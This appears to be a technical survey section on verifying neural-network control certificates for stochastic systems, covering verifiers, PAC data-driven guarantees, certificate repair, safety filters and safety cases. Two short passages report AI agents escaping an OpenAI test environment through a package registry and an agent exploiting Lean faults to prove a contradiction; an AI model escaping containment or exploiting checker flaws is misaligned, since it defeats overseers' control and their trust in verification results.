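The experiments covered the three tasks from Žikelić and colleagues, a harder layout of the linear task, and a few larger systems. The policy and the certificate each had three hidden layers of 128 units. Each setting had ten runs with different random seeds and a 30-minute limit. A setting counted as failed if three or more runs did not finish. The verifier refined the grid only around spurious counterexamples.

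The inverted pendulum shows what each improvement contributes. The table gives average run times in seconds for five required probabilities of success.

| Verifier | 80% | 90% | 99% | 99.99% | 99.9999% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both improvements | 77 | 71 | 85 | 107 | 137 |
| Logarithmic certificate only | 226 | 229 | 216 | 239 | 218 |
| Tighter Lipschitz bounds only | 108 | 191 | Failed | Failed | Failed |
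| Neither | 721 | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

With the logarithmic certificate alone, the run time barely depends on the required probability, as expected if steepness was the obstacle. Tighter Lipschitz bounds speed up the search, but the ordinary certificate still fails at high probabilities. With both improvements, the loop certified a probability of 99.9999% on all four two-variable tasks, in average times between 42 seconds and about three minutes. For the pendulum, this lowered the proven upper bound on the probability of failure from about 8% in the original experiments to one in a million.

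Larger systems were harder to certify. The loop certified a linear system with three variables at 99.9999% in under eight minutes. It certified a planar robot, also with three variables, at 99.99% but failed at 99.9999%. In preliminary tests on a four-variable system, it certified 99.99% within 90 minutes for only five of the ten seeds.

Badings and colleagues also started the loop from policies trained with four other reinforcement learning algorithms, for between 10,000 and a million steps. No single setting worked for all of these policies. One setting succeeded with every pendulum policy but failed with some of the longest-trained policies on two other tasks, and a second setting did the reverse. The loop retrained the policies, so these results provide little evidence about whether a controller that must stay fixed can be certified.

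### Solvers, splitting and linear bounds

A grid with Lipschitz constants is one of several ways to cover a continuous set of states. Another is to give an SMT solver the network, the dynamics and the negated certificate condition as one set of formulas. The solver dReal accepts functions such as sines and exponentials, but it works to a numerical tolerance, so it may report a violation where none exists. Kong and colleagues note that these spurious counterexamples can add rounds of training.

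Mixed-integer programming can check a certificate's conditions exactly for networks of ReLU units by giving each unit an on/off variable. With 128 units there are up to 2^128 on/off patterns, though a good solver rules out most of them in groups. The method does not apply directly to smooth units or general nonlinear dynamics. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) attributes the poor scaling of solver-based methods partly to their limited use of graphics processors, which do many simple calculations in parallel.

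Branch and bound suits that hardware better. The program quickly computes a bound on the condition over a box of states. If the bound proves the condition, that box needs no more checking. Otherwise the program splits the box and checks each piece the same way, so most of the computation goes to regions where the condition only just holds.

The efficiency of this search depends on how tight the quickly computed bound is. For the car, interval bound propagation takes offsets between −1 and 1, calculates that the action lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and adds the two ranges to get next offsets between −1.5 and 1.5. This range is too wide because the method ignores that the action depends on the offset. Linear bound propagation bounds each quantity above and below by linear functions of the input, so it can calculate x − 0.5x = 0.5x and get the exact range, −0.5 to 0.5.

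The method encloses the output of each nonlinear unit between two straight lines. If the input z to a ReLU unit lies between −1 and 3, its output lies between 0 and 0.75(z + 1). Smaller boxes bring the lines closer together. The program α,β-CROWN combines these bounds with branch and bound and can process tens of thousands of boxes at once. It accepts the controller, dynamics and certificate as a single chain of calculations, and an engineer can switch certificates by changing a few lines of code.

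*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) extended linear bounds to continuous-time systems without random noise. For these systems, the condition to be checked includes the network's slope as well as its value. By the chain rule, the slope is a product of one matrix per layer, and the method bounds each product of two uncertain quantities above and below by linear functions. It bounds the dynamics with a first-order Taylor expansion plus a guaranteed limit on the error. It then covers the state space with triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and splits any unresolved piece along its longest edge.

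On two benchmarks, with certificates of two hidden layers of 64 units, the new method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while the solver dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds on the same networks. On two others, dReal ran out of time, while the new method finished in 25 and 145 seconds, the second time for a network with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 units. All of this ran on a single graphics card from 2016. The hardest case, apparently the cart-pole with its four state variables, took 36 minutes and required about three million regions, although its network was one of the smaller ones.

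For the two systems with a control input, these proofs show that at every state in the certified region some permitted action keeps the system safe, but not that a particular learned controller chooses that action. To use such a certificate, an engineer needs either a filter that overrides unsafe actions or a second check that uses the controller's own action in the formula.

### Verification in continuous time

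Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, built a verifier for stochastic differential equations. The generator of V depends only on the present state, so the verifier doesn't have to average over next states, but it must bound V's first and second derivatives. Its interval bounds on the generator were much looser than those on V, and cells often failed at first. The verifier splits each failing cell in half along every axis, up to five times for the pendulum.

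The experiments covered a pendulum and a two-variable geometric Brownian motion, both with fixed controllers. The pendulum's controller was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, trained without noise, and its certificate had hidden layers of 32 units. The initial grids had 160,000 cells for the pendulum and 40,000 for the Brownian motion. On a laptop, training needed about 3 verifications for the pendulum, averaging 14.9 seconds each, and about 11 for the Brownian motion, averaging 21.1 seconds each. The required probability was 90% both for reaching the target safely and for staying there afterwards.

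The theorem behind the second figure is wrong. It requires V to fall on average only outside a small inner region of the target, but the proof assumes V is a supermartingale at all times after the system first enters that region. Each time the system drifts out of the inner region, it has another chance to leave the target. In the continuous version of the lane-keeping car, V(x) = x² meets the theorem's stay condition with an inner region of about 1.4 and an outer limit of about 4.5 centimetres. The theorem gives a 90% chance of staying within the outer limit for ever, but the car typically leaves it within a few minutes.

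Neustroev and colleagues assume that the noise vanishes at the resting point. Neither the car nor their own pendulum meets this assumption. The pendulum's noise has constant strength, so the pendulum eventually leaves any bounded target with probability 1. The error does not affect the argument for reaching the target safely, which ends once the system enters the inner region. Kong and colleagues use only that argument.

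### How large the verified systems are

For stochastic systems, the highest dimension with a full proof appears to be five, which Kong and colleagues achieved with geometric Brownian motion. Their ten-dimensional result has only a PAC guarantee. For discrete-time systems, Badings and colleagues reached four dimensions in half of their runs. Their certificates and controllers each have about 33,000 weights.

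Certificates for systems without random noise are easier to check because the verifier doesn't have to bound an expectation. The largest certificate that Vertovec and colleagues checked has about 66,000 weights, and their largest system has four variables. Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2021), in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, used a small network to certify a larger noise-free system, a linear one with eight variables. The number of variables is only a rough measure of difficulty, since a linear system with eight variables can be easier to verify than a strongly nonlinear one with four.

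### When the checker is wrong

A verifier is a program, and no later step in the loop catches its errors. If it wrongly accepts some invalid certificates, a long search is more likely to find one than a single attempt, because the loop keeps changing the candidate until the verifier accepts it.

Rounding is one source of error. The theorems apply to exact real numbers, whereas graphics processors often calculate with 32-bit numbers, which have about seven significant digits. Near one million, consecutive 32-bit numbers are 0.0625 apart, so a program cannot reliably check whether an ordinary certificate falls by 0.01 there. The logarithmic form has a further advantage here, because the natural logarithm of one million is about 13.8, where the gap is about a millionth. A verifier can guard against rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that rounding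 can only make the check stricter.

Floating-point error has produced false guarantees for image classifiers. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Jia and Rinard found images that a network misclassified within regions where a verifier had declared it robust. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues designed networks with hidden faults that a supposedly exact verifier missed. Neither attack involved a control certificate, but checking one involves similar arithmetic.

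Tolerances need the same care. In one example, Li and colleagues have α,β-CROWN accept a decrease condition if the result is below 0.000001, rather than below zero, to avoid trouble at the resting point. This is reasonable for a stability proof that excludes a small neighbourhood of that point. But for a barrier function that must reach 1 before the system becomes unsafe, an unrecorded rise of 0.000001 per step would add 3.6 percentage points to the failure bound over the car's 36,000-step drive.

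A verifier can also check the wrong set of states. As printed, Neustroev and colleagues' rule selects a cell for the decrease check only if V is at or below the unsafe level throughout the cell. It skips cells where V crosses that level, even though V must also decrease at some states in them. Badings and colleagues avoid this by checking every cell in which V might be below the level.

One safeguard is for the verifier to produce a proof that a second, simpler program can check. Anyone can check a counterexample by inserting the reported state into the condition and calculating the result, but a report that no counterexample exists is harder to confirm. Marabou, a solver for neural networks, can produce checkable proofs for networks with piecewise-linear units such as ReLU. In 2014, dReal's developers described how to generate and check proofs of its "no violation" answers. The Lean proofs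 in *LLM2Cert* go further by covering every logical step, but only for short formulas without random noise. In Li and colleagues' examples, α,β-CROWN returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown" without a separate proof.

The final list of cells from branch and bound could serve as most of a proof. A second program would confirm that the cells cover the state space and recompute the bound in each one with safe rounding, without repeating the search for a good way to split the space. But if both programs read the same file describing the dynamics, the noise and the unsafe set, they will both miss any mistake in that file.

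## Certificates when the dynamics are unknown or change

The proof in a verified certificate applies to the dynamics function and noise distribution that the engineer supplied, and engineers rarely know either exactly. They can learn a model from data and allow for its error, prove a bound that holds for a whole set of noise distributions, or fit the certificate directly to samples of the system's behaviour. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) calls the first approach indirect and the third direct.

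### Allowing for error in the model

Suppose an engineer fits the model of the lane-keeping car to track data and shows that, apart from the noise, the model's prediction of the next offset is never wrong by more than a centimetre. The certificate's one-step condition must then hold for every error in that range. For B(x) = x², the largest expected rise per step increases from 0.0001 to about 0.00023, and the bound for 100 steps from 2% to 3.3%.

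Justifying the one-centimetre limit is the hard part. Samari and colleagues note that the mismatch between a learned model and the real system is still difficult to quantify, which largely restricts the indirect approach to linear systems and a few classes of nonlinear ones.

An engineer who trusts the dynamics but not the noise model can use an ambiguity set, which is a set of distributions that should include the true one. The x² certificate covers one such set, all noise with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.01. Another common choice is every distribution within a given Wasserstein distance of the recorded data. The Wasserstein distance is how far probability must move, on average, to turn one distribution into another. *Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control* (2026) uses a finite-sample bound on this distance to determine how large the set must be. *Distributionally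 Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications* (2025) defines a barrier certificate whose safety bound holds for every distribution in the set.

This protection can make the bound much weaker. If a certificate must hold for every distribution within half a centimetre of the car's Gaussian noise, measured as a root-mean-square distance, the x² bound rises only to about 3.3%. The exponential certificate gave a bound of 10^−430 for the Gaussian noise alone, but no certificate can prove a failure probability below about 0.25% for the whole set. This is because the set includes noise that jolts the car by a metre once in 40,000 steps, and those jolts alone push it out of its lane in 0.25% of 100-step runs.

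### Error rate and confidence

Direct methods usually give a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee with two parameters, an error rate ε and a confidence parameter δ. The error rate bounds the probability that the certificate's conditions fail on a fresh sample. The confidence parameter bounds the probability that the original samples were so unrepresentative that the first bound is false. The confidence is 1 − δ.

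The bound on the probability that the system fails comes from the certificate itself, like the b in the barrier conditions, not from either of these numbers. Kong and colleagues built a ten-variable certificate from samples, and its failure bound is valid only if the conditions also hold on the states that the error rate leaves uncovered.

Scenario optimisation, which Calafiore and Campi proposed in 2006, is the standard way to obtain such a guarantee. The engineer writes the certificate as a weighted sum of fixed functions, such as polynomial terms, and looks for weights that satisfy the conditions at every sample. If the optimisation problem is convex, has m weights and uses N samples, the guarantee holds when

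N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m).

For ten weights, an error rate of 0.01 and a confidence parameter of one in a million, this gives 200 × (13.8 + 10), or about 4,760 samples.

The number of weights matters because at most m samples determine the solution of such a problem. Removing any of the others would leave the solution unchanged, so they serve as tests that the solution has passed. A certificate fixed before anyone saw the data would need only about 1,375 samples, by the same reasoning as the 3/n rule for clean tests. The samples beyond that number are needed because the ten weights are fitted to the data and because the formula has some slack.

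Raising the confidence level takes far fewer additional samples than lowering the error rate. Lowering δ to one in a trillion raises the requirement to about 7,530 samples, whereas lowering ε to 0.001 raises it to about 47,600.

The error rate is a share of whatever the engineer samples, so its meaning differs between methods:

| Problem | What the engineer samples | What the engineer must already know | What the guarantee covers |
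|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown noise, limited horizon | Disturbances | The dynamics | Every certified state |
| Unknown noise, no time limit | Disturbances | The dynamics and the range of disturbances | Every certified state |
| Unknown dynamics and noise | Single transitions | The safe set | Most states, for one step |
| Unknown dynamics without noise | Whole trajectories | Lipschitz constants | A fresh random trajectory |

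### Known dynamics, unknown noise

Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, sample only the disturbances. Their certificate h is positive at the states it certifies and at most zero outside the safe set. For each sampled disturbance and every safe state, h at the next state must be at least 0.99 times its current value. A new disturbance that violates this condition at any safe state counts towards the error rate ε. From every certified state, the system stays safe for k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^k.

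In one example with two state variables, ε was 0.01 and the confidence was 99.9%, so the probability of staying safe for five steps was at least 95.1%. The certificate was apparently a polynomial with 15 coefficients, for which the formula requires about 4,380 disturbances. The certified states filled 65% of the safe set, compared with 45% for a method that required safety under every possible disturbance.

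The bound weakens quickly as the horizon grows. With ε = 0.01, it falls to 37% after 100 steps. For this bound to show that the lane-keeping car meets its limit of one departure in a million one-hour drives, ε would have to be about 3 × 10^−11. With ten weights and the same one-in-a-million confidence parameter, reaching that ε would take 1.7 trillion disturbances, or more than 5,000 years of recordings at ten per second.

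A second method in the same study requires its condition to hold only on average over the disturbances. It gives useful bounds for a noisy jet-engine model on which the stricter method certifies nothing. But its confidence level applies to one state chosen in advance, not to all states at once. The same data could be misleading about the next state the system visits, so an engineer cannot multiply the one-step bounds along a random path.

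Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, remove the time limit in two stages. They first look for a robust invariant set, a set of safe states that no possible disturbance can make the system leave. They then use sampled disturbances to bound the probability that the system reaches this set within a fixed number of steps without becoming unsafe. Under their assumptions, a robust invariant set exists if and only if some starting state gives the system a positive chance of staying safe forever.

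For the car with noise that never exceeds 0.4, the offsets up to 0.8 form such a set. The guarantee covers every certified starting state, but the engineer has to know the range of the disturbances beforehand. The engineer cannot determine that range from samples, because the next gust may be stronger than any on record.

### Unknown dynamics

When the dynamics are also unknown, *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) offers a guarantee for only a single step. The method draws states at random from the safe set and records the next state after each. With confidence 1 − δ, at least a fraction 1 − α₁ of the safe states then have a probability of at least 1 − α₂ of staying safe for one step.

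The experiments set α₁ and α₂ to 5% and δ to one in a million. Nine test systems required between 15,053 and 114,253 transitions, and the basic method certified five of them. The sample size depends on the number of coefficients in the certificate, not directly on the number of state variables, so the paper predicts that the approach should scale well. But judging from the reported sample sizes, the number of coefficients doubled with each extra variable, from 4 with two variables to 128 with seven.

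The method can certify a higher safety probability if a simulator can return to the same state and sample more transitions from it. With one transition from each of 1,000 states, the method certified a one-step safety probability of 80% for 80% of states. With ten transitions from each, the certified probability rose to 96% for the same share of states.

This guarantee does not cover every state or a whole trajectory. The study suggests applying it again at every step, since the current state is probably covered. That works only if the system does not visit uncovered states disproportionately often. In a lane two metres wide, for example, the uncovered 5% could be the central ten centimetres, where the lane-keeping car spends nearly all its time.

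The certificate also adds nothing to the basic method. A function that is zero throughout the safe set passes whenever all the sampled transitions stay in the set, and no function passes if one of them leaves. The method therefore only checks whether any sampled transition leaves the safe set, and counting those failures directly gives a tighter bound. With 15,053 safe transitions, the failure rate over random states and disturbances is at most 0.09%, compared with 0.25% from the study's formula at the same confidence.

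The study also corrects a 2020 PAC theorem whose proof used the same samples at two levels. It questions several later PAC proofs that apply a bound valid for one fixed function to a function selected using the data. An assessor can check for both problems by asking which samples were used to choose the certificate and which were used to test it.

### Why counting weights fails for neural networks

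Badings and colleagues trained certificates with about 33,000 weights. For m = 33,000, ε = 0.01 and δ = one in a million, the scenario formula would require about 6.6 million samples. But the formula doesn't apply to these certificates, because training a neural network is not a convex problem and more than m samples may determine the result.

An older theory replaces the number of weights with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that a class of functions can label in every possible way. It applies to neural networks, and Wu and colleagues give a version for black-box certificates. For a VC dimension of 33,000, their formula requires about 137 million samples. Deep networks can have a VC dimension larger than their number of weights.

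Newer methods count the samples that determined the result. These samples form a compression set, a subset of the data from which the training algorithm would produce the same certificate. If 1,000 samples have a compression set of four, the other 996 act as tests, regardless of how many weights the network has.

*Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025) builds this count into training. Its algorithm lists the trajectories that changed the direction of training, and the error rate depends on the list's length. The algorithm also adds any difficult trajectories it has to discard to reach a low enough loss.

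The study tested the method on a two-variable jet-engine model with a random starting state and no noise. Training on 1,000 trajectories took about six minutes and gave an average error rate of 1.5% at 99% confidence. By the study's formula, this error rate corresponds to a compression set of three or four trajectories.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 98.5%, the certificate's conditions hold along a new trajectory whose starting state comes from the same distribution. They might still fail for particular starting states. The guarantee covers the time between recorded points only if the engineer has valid Lipschitz constants for the unknown dynamics, but the experiment used estimates.

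An earlier method gave a guarantee for every trajectory at the same confidence, but needed 257,149 pairs of states and about 85 minutes on the same model. Rickard and colleagues calculate that the earlier method would need at least 10^19 samples on a system with four variables. Their own method used 100 trajectories on that system and gave an error rate of 21%.

The 1.5% bound on failure is weaker than the bound from simply counting unsafe trajectories. If all 1,000 trajectories were safe, the probability of an unsafe one would be at most 0.46% at 99% confidence, without any certificate. The certificate has other uses, such as showing how close a state is to danger, and Rickard and colleagues plan to use it to design controllers.

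### Reclaiming a certificate after a local change

A certificate can also become invalid after deployment, when a floor gets wet or someone leaves a pallet in a corridor. *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles* (2026) handles obstacles whose movement the engineer has modelled in advance, but other changes are unforeseen.

Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025), in *VeRecycle*, work out how much of a reach-avoid certificate survives when the dynamics change in one region. The engineer must know where the change is, but not what it did. Let ρ be the original probability of success and v the lowest value (strictly, the infimum) of the certificate in the changed region. If v is at least 1, the certificate still proves a success probability of

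min(ρ, 1 − 1/v).

For the car, V(x) = 100x² proved a 99% chance of getting back to the centre without leaving the lane. Suppose loose gravel makes the dynamics unknown at offsets of half a metre or more. V is at least 25 there, so the certificate still proves a 96% chance (1 − 1/25) of getting back to the centre without reaching the gravel.

The proof treats the whole changed region as unsafe. By Ville's inequality, V reaches 25 with probability at most 1/25, and until it does, the car is in states where the old one-step condition still holds. The same certificate can't guarantee a higher probability unless the engineer knows more about the change, because the new dynamics might trap the system in that region permanently. If the gravel came within a tenth of a metre of the centre, v would be 1 and there would be no guarantee.

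The exact value of v is hard to compute for a neural certificate, so VeRecycle uses interval bound propagation to compute a lower bound on v. This can only make the reclaimed probability too low.

The experiments used a simulated warehouse with nine rooms and combined nine navigation tasks with changes in seven rooms. Two of the nine tasks had tight certificates, with high values in every room except those where the robot starts and finishes. On these two tasks, VeRecycle reclaimed an average success probability of 65%, compared with 53% for certification from scratch. Certifying from scratch took about 15 minutes per task, roughly a thousand times as long as VeRecycle.

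Looser certificates can have low values in rooms the robot does not need to enter, so a change there lowers the guarantee more than it should. For this reason, VeRecycle guaranteed only 24% on average when the robot had to cross the whole warehouse and the changed room was next to its destination. A slower method that retrained the old certificates reached 40%.

A robot with certified controllers for several routes can also avoid the affected rooms. In one example, the guarantee for the original route fell to zero, but an alternative route through four certified stages had a success probability of about 34%.

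### Patching a certificate around a new obstacle

*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with new obstacles. The method requires the obstacle's exact extent, which a perception system supplies, and assumes that the dynamics are known, unchanged and free of noise. If the perception system underestimates the obstacle's size, the repaired proof covers the wrong unsafe set.

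The method searches for a new certificate only inside a box around the obstacle and keeps the old certificate and policy elsewhere. It first holds the policy fixed and uses a linear program to adjust only the last layer of an existing certificate network. If that fails, it also adjusts the policy inside the box. As a last resort, it retrains both networks there. A final check confirms that the old and new certificates are compatible wherever the system can enter or leave the box.

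Lv and colleagues added five obstacles, one after another, to each of four small control problems and repaired every certificate. The first repair took between 50 seconds and 16 minutes. Most later repairs needed only the linear program and took between 11 and 85 seconds on average, depending on the problem. After five obstacles, the average reward was 16.2% lower than the original policy's.

The reported average speed-up of repair over full retraining is 17.3 times, but it covers only the three cases in which retraining finished within two hours. The individual speed-ups were about 22, 26 and 3.5 times.

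Until the repair finishes, the system has no valid certificate for its surroundings. A mining robot can stop and wait for a minute, but a car at 108 km/h travels 1.5 kilometres in 50 seconds.

### Filters that change unsafe actions

A runtime filter can respond within a single step by checking each action the policy proposes and replacing any unsafe ones. Many filters use a control barrier function h, which measures the safety margin. They permit only actions that keep h from decreasing too fast, and choose the permitted action closest to the proposed one.

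Suppose a car is x metres to the right of its reference line and the lane's right edge is at x = 1. Each step, steering moves the car sideways by u metres, and gusts add at most 0.02. Let h = 1 − x be the margin, and let the filter require at least half of it to remain after each step. At x = 0.8 the margin is 0.2, so the next offset must be at most 0.9. If the policy outputs u = 0.15, the filter reduces it to 0.08, so that even the worst gust moves the car no further than 0.9. If the policy outputs u = −0.3, the filter doesn't change it.

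The proof does not depend on the policy's weights, so retraining the policy does not invalidate it, and nobody has to verify a large network. But the filter needs a correct model of how actions change the margin, a limit on the disturbances and an accurate reading of the current state. If the offset sensor reads 0.1 too low, the filter in this example could steer the car to the edge of its lane.

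A permitted action must also exist at every state the filter allows. Distance to an obstacle is therefore a poor margin for a moving car. At 30 metres per second, with a maximum deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 56 metres to stop. At 40 metres from the obstacle the margin is still positive, but no action can prevent a collision. A valid h has to subtract the braking distance from the distance to the obstacle.

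*Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control* guarantees safety at each step where the planner finds a feasible plan, but does not show that the planner will find one at the next step.

No finite worst-case margin can cover unbounded noise. *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* designs the controller and the control barrier function together for linear systems, and extends the approach to safety filters and uncertain noise distributions.

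*Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (Cherenson, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a certified backup policy instead of a control barrier function. Its filter searches for a time to switch from the main policy to the backup. It tests candidate times on sampled disturbances and compares the share of failures with a threshold that allows for error in the noise distribution. The paper includes tests on a simple vehicle model, a racing car and a fighter jet. The filter searches for only one number, the switching time, but it needs an already certified backup policy.

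A filter takes time at every step, whereas a repair is done once. Lv and colleagues compared their repairs with shielding, a form of runtime filtering, over 200 runs of one control problem with three new obstacles. Shielding intervened 1,354 times, took 573 seconds in total and succeeded in 97% of runs. The repairs took 96 seconds, and every run succeeded. If shielding takes about the same time on every run, repair takes less time overall after about 34 runs, so a filter makes more sense for an obstacle that will soon be gone.

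## What a certificate contributes to a safety case

Suppose a verifier has accepted a certificate for the lane-keeping car. The developer now has a theorem about one network, one model and one set of forbidden states, and wants to use it to support a claim about a car on a motorway. Getting from the theorem to the claim takes six premises:

1. The unsafe set contains every state that counts as the hazard.
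2. The model covers everything that the real car and its disturbances can do.
3. The controller receives the true state.
4. The software in the car computes the function that the verifier checked, and does so on time.
5. The theorem is correct, and so is the program that checked its conditions.
6. Every drive starts in the certified initial set and stays within the certified domain and horizon.

If all six are true, the probability that the car leaves its lane during a drive is at most b, the certified bound. If any is false, the theorem still holds for the model, but the bound may not hold for the car.

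Rushby breaks the assurance of any system into four claims: the requirements match the customer's intent, the assumptions describe the world, the specification meets the requirements, and the implementation meets the specification. If the trained network is the specification, a certificate is direct evidence only for the third claim.

### The hazard and the model

A wheel crosses the line when the car's offset exceeds 0.85 metres, or at a smaller offset if the car is not pointing straight along its lane. When the car points two degrees towards the line, a front wheel 1.4 metres ahead of the car's centre sits about 5 centimetres further out and crosses at an offset of 0.8 metres. An unsafe set that ignores heading omits those states, so the certificate bounds the probability that the offset exceeds 0.85 metres, not the probability that a wheel crosses the line.

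A hazard analysis, or a camera aimed at the wheels, would probably catch this mistake, but other hazards may not occur to anyone. Rushby addresses this by making "these are the only hazards" a subclaim, so that reviewers can ask how the team searched, how diligently, and how well the method has worked before. No proof can settle that subclaim. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, quote the computer scientist Cliff Jones, who stressed that mathematics can show that a program satisfies its specification but not that the specification is useful.

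For the second premise, Rushby gives the example of the crash of one of NASA's X-15 rocket planes, which killed the pilot. Investigators implicated the plane's adaptive controller, which adjusted itself in flight, though it was not at fault by itself. It behaved badly after one of the plane's control surfaces had lost 80% of its effect. A certificate for the intact aircraft would have been valid, but it would not have applied after that loss.

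The usual evidence for a model is system identification, in which engineers fit the model to measured motion and then test its predictions on fresh data. This works well for ordinary disturbances but poorly for rare ones. If 10,000 independent fresh steps contain no disturbance outside the modelled range, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of such disturbances is 3 in 10,000 steps, or about 11 in a one-hour drive. To show by measurement alone that they occur in at most one drive in a million, the team would need three million drives without one, as many as a direct test of the car would need. The evidence about rare disturbances therefore has to come partly from physics, such as a limit on the side force that wind can exert on a car of this shape.

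A model can also leave out something the system can do. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes how AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test environment in July 2026. OpenAI had tested the environment assuming that its package registry only fetched software. The deployed registry could also send requests to other servers, and the agents used this to escape. A safety proof based on the tested model would have been valid, but the agents would still have escaped.

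### Sensors, code and timing

In 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes on Air France flight 447. The autopilot detected the problem and handed control to the pilots, and the aircraft crashed. A similar problem in a car can go undetected. If the car's camera follows an old lane marking 40 centimetres from the new one, the controller will accurately steer the car to the wrong position.

Engineers can support the third premise by comparing the camera's estimates with surveyed positions, adding a second kind of sensor, and proving the certificate for any measurement error up to a stated limit. That limit then becomes a requirement for the sensor supplier. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* uses proofs in this way. Once a proof about a feedback loop succeeds, each component's formal model serves as its requirements.

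A learned perception system may be unable to meet such a requirement with the confidence the case needs. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, argue from a dependability perspective that nobody can assure the accuracy of a model of the world built by machine learning. If they are right, accurate perception is the weakest premise in the safety case for any car that steers by camera, however good its certificate. A vision system can fail in ways that nobody has listed, unlike an airspeed probe, which fails in a few well-understood ways.

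The fourth premise fails if an engineer compresses the network's weights from 32 bits to 8 so that it runs on a cheaper chip. The compressed network is a different function, and the certificate doesn't cover it. The engineer can fix this by running the verifier on the compressed network, then using code proof or exhaustive comparison to show that the car's software reproduces it. Timing needs its own analysis, since a car at 108 km/h travels three metres in a tenth of a second. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) include the delay in their proof, which holds for any reaction time up to a stated maximum. Hardware faults remain, but ordinary software engineering helps more with this premise than with any other.

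### The theorem and its checker

Published theorems can be false, such as the guarantee of permanent safety that So and colleagues refuted. Rounding errors can also cause a verifier to give wrong results. Proof assistants are more reliable but not perfect. Kang and Kim report that version 4.34.0 of Lean fixed three faults that could have let it accept invalid proofs. AI testing found the faults, and an OpenAI agent used one to construct two separate proofs of a contradiction, from which any statement follows.

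A second, independently written checker reduces this doubt considerably. The underlying mathematics could also be inconsistent, and a theory as strong as Lean's cannot prove its own consistency. This is the least worrying doubt in the list, because it applies to every other proof in the theory and logicians have studied the question for a century.

### The limits of use

If the certified initial set extends only to an offset of 20 centimetres, the certificate does not apply when a driver switches on lane keeping in the middle of a swerve, at an offset of 60 centimetres. On a two-hour drive, a one-hour certificate gives a bound for the second hour only if the car is back in the initial set when that hour begins.

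Software can enforce much of the sixth premise by refusing to engage outside the initial set, tracking elapsed time, and returning control to the driver when it rains. Rushby gives a reason for building such monitors as small, separate programs. Suppose the main controller does something dangerous on one drive in 1,000, and there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the monitor contains any fault. The probability that both fail on a drive is then at most the product of the two, one in a million.

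Engineers cannot normally multiply two failure rates like this, because the same difficult conditions may cause both programs to fail. The calculation works here because the second number is the probability that a fault exists, which does not vary with road conditions. It is valid only if the monitor checks the right property. The monitor also relies on its sensors, so it can't detect a condition that nobody thought to measure.

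### Adding doubt to the bound

Let F mean that the car leaves its lane on a given drive, and let A mean that all six premises hold on that drive. Every departure happens either with all the premises true or with at least one false, so

P(F) = P(F and A) + P(F and not A) ≤ b + P(not A).

The first term is at most b because the car behaves as the model does while the premises hold. The second is at most the probability that at least one premise is false. That probability is at most the sum of the six premises' separate probabilities of being false, whether or not the premises are independent. If each premise has a one-in-1,000 chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 0.6%.

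The bound b is a frequency over random gusts in the model, while most of P(not A) expresses how unsure the assessors are. Adding them gives the probability of failure that a well-informed assessor should assign.

The exponential certificate for the car with Gaussian noise gave b = e^−990. If the only doubt is a one-in-1,000 chance that the model is wrong, the total is 0.001 + e^−990, which equals 0.001 to more than 400 decimal places. The x² certificate has a bound of 2%, which makes the total 2.1%, so a better certificate would help a great deal in that case. Once b is well below the doubt, the developer should stop improving the certificate and work on the premises.

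### What clean drives add

The sum assumes the worst about a false premise, namely that the car then leaves its lane on every drive. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a less pessimistic formula:

R = P_ok × R_ok + (1 − P_ok) × R_not-ok.

Here P_ok is the confidence that the argument is right, R_ok is the risk if the argument is right, and R_not-ok is the risk if it is wrong. The certificate supplies R_ok. Ordinary testing can limit R_not-ok, since a car that leaves its lane on every drive would soon fail a test.

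Let d be the probability that a premise is false, and r the unknown failure rate per drive in that case. The probability that a premise is false, n drives are clean and the next one fails is d(1 − r)^n r. This is largest when r = 1/(n + 1), where it is about d/(2.718(n + 1)). The probability of n clean drives is at least 1 − d when b is negligible, so dividing that maximum by 1 − d gives an upper limit on the chance that the next drive fails after n clean ones. The table shows how many clean drives bring this limit down to one in a million.

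| Doubt about the premises before testing | Clean drives needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 370 |
| 1% | 3,700 |
| 10% | 41,000 |
| 50% | 368,000 |

Without a certificate, the car needed about three million failure-free drives. That figure came from a stricter test, a 95% upper limit on the failure rate, so the comparison is not exact. But the certificate still greatly reduces the number of drives needed, even for an assessor who begins with 10% doubt.

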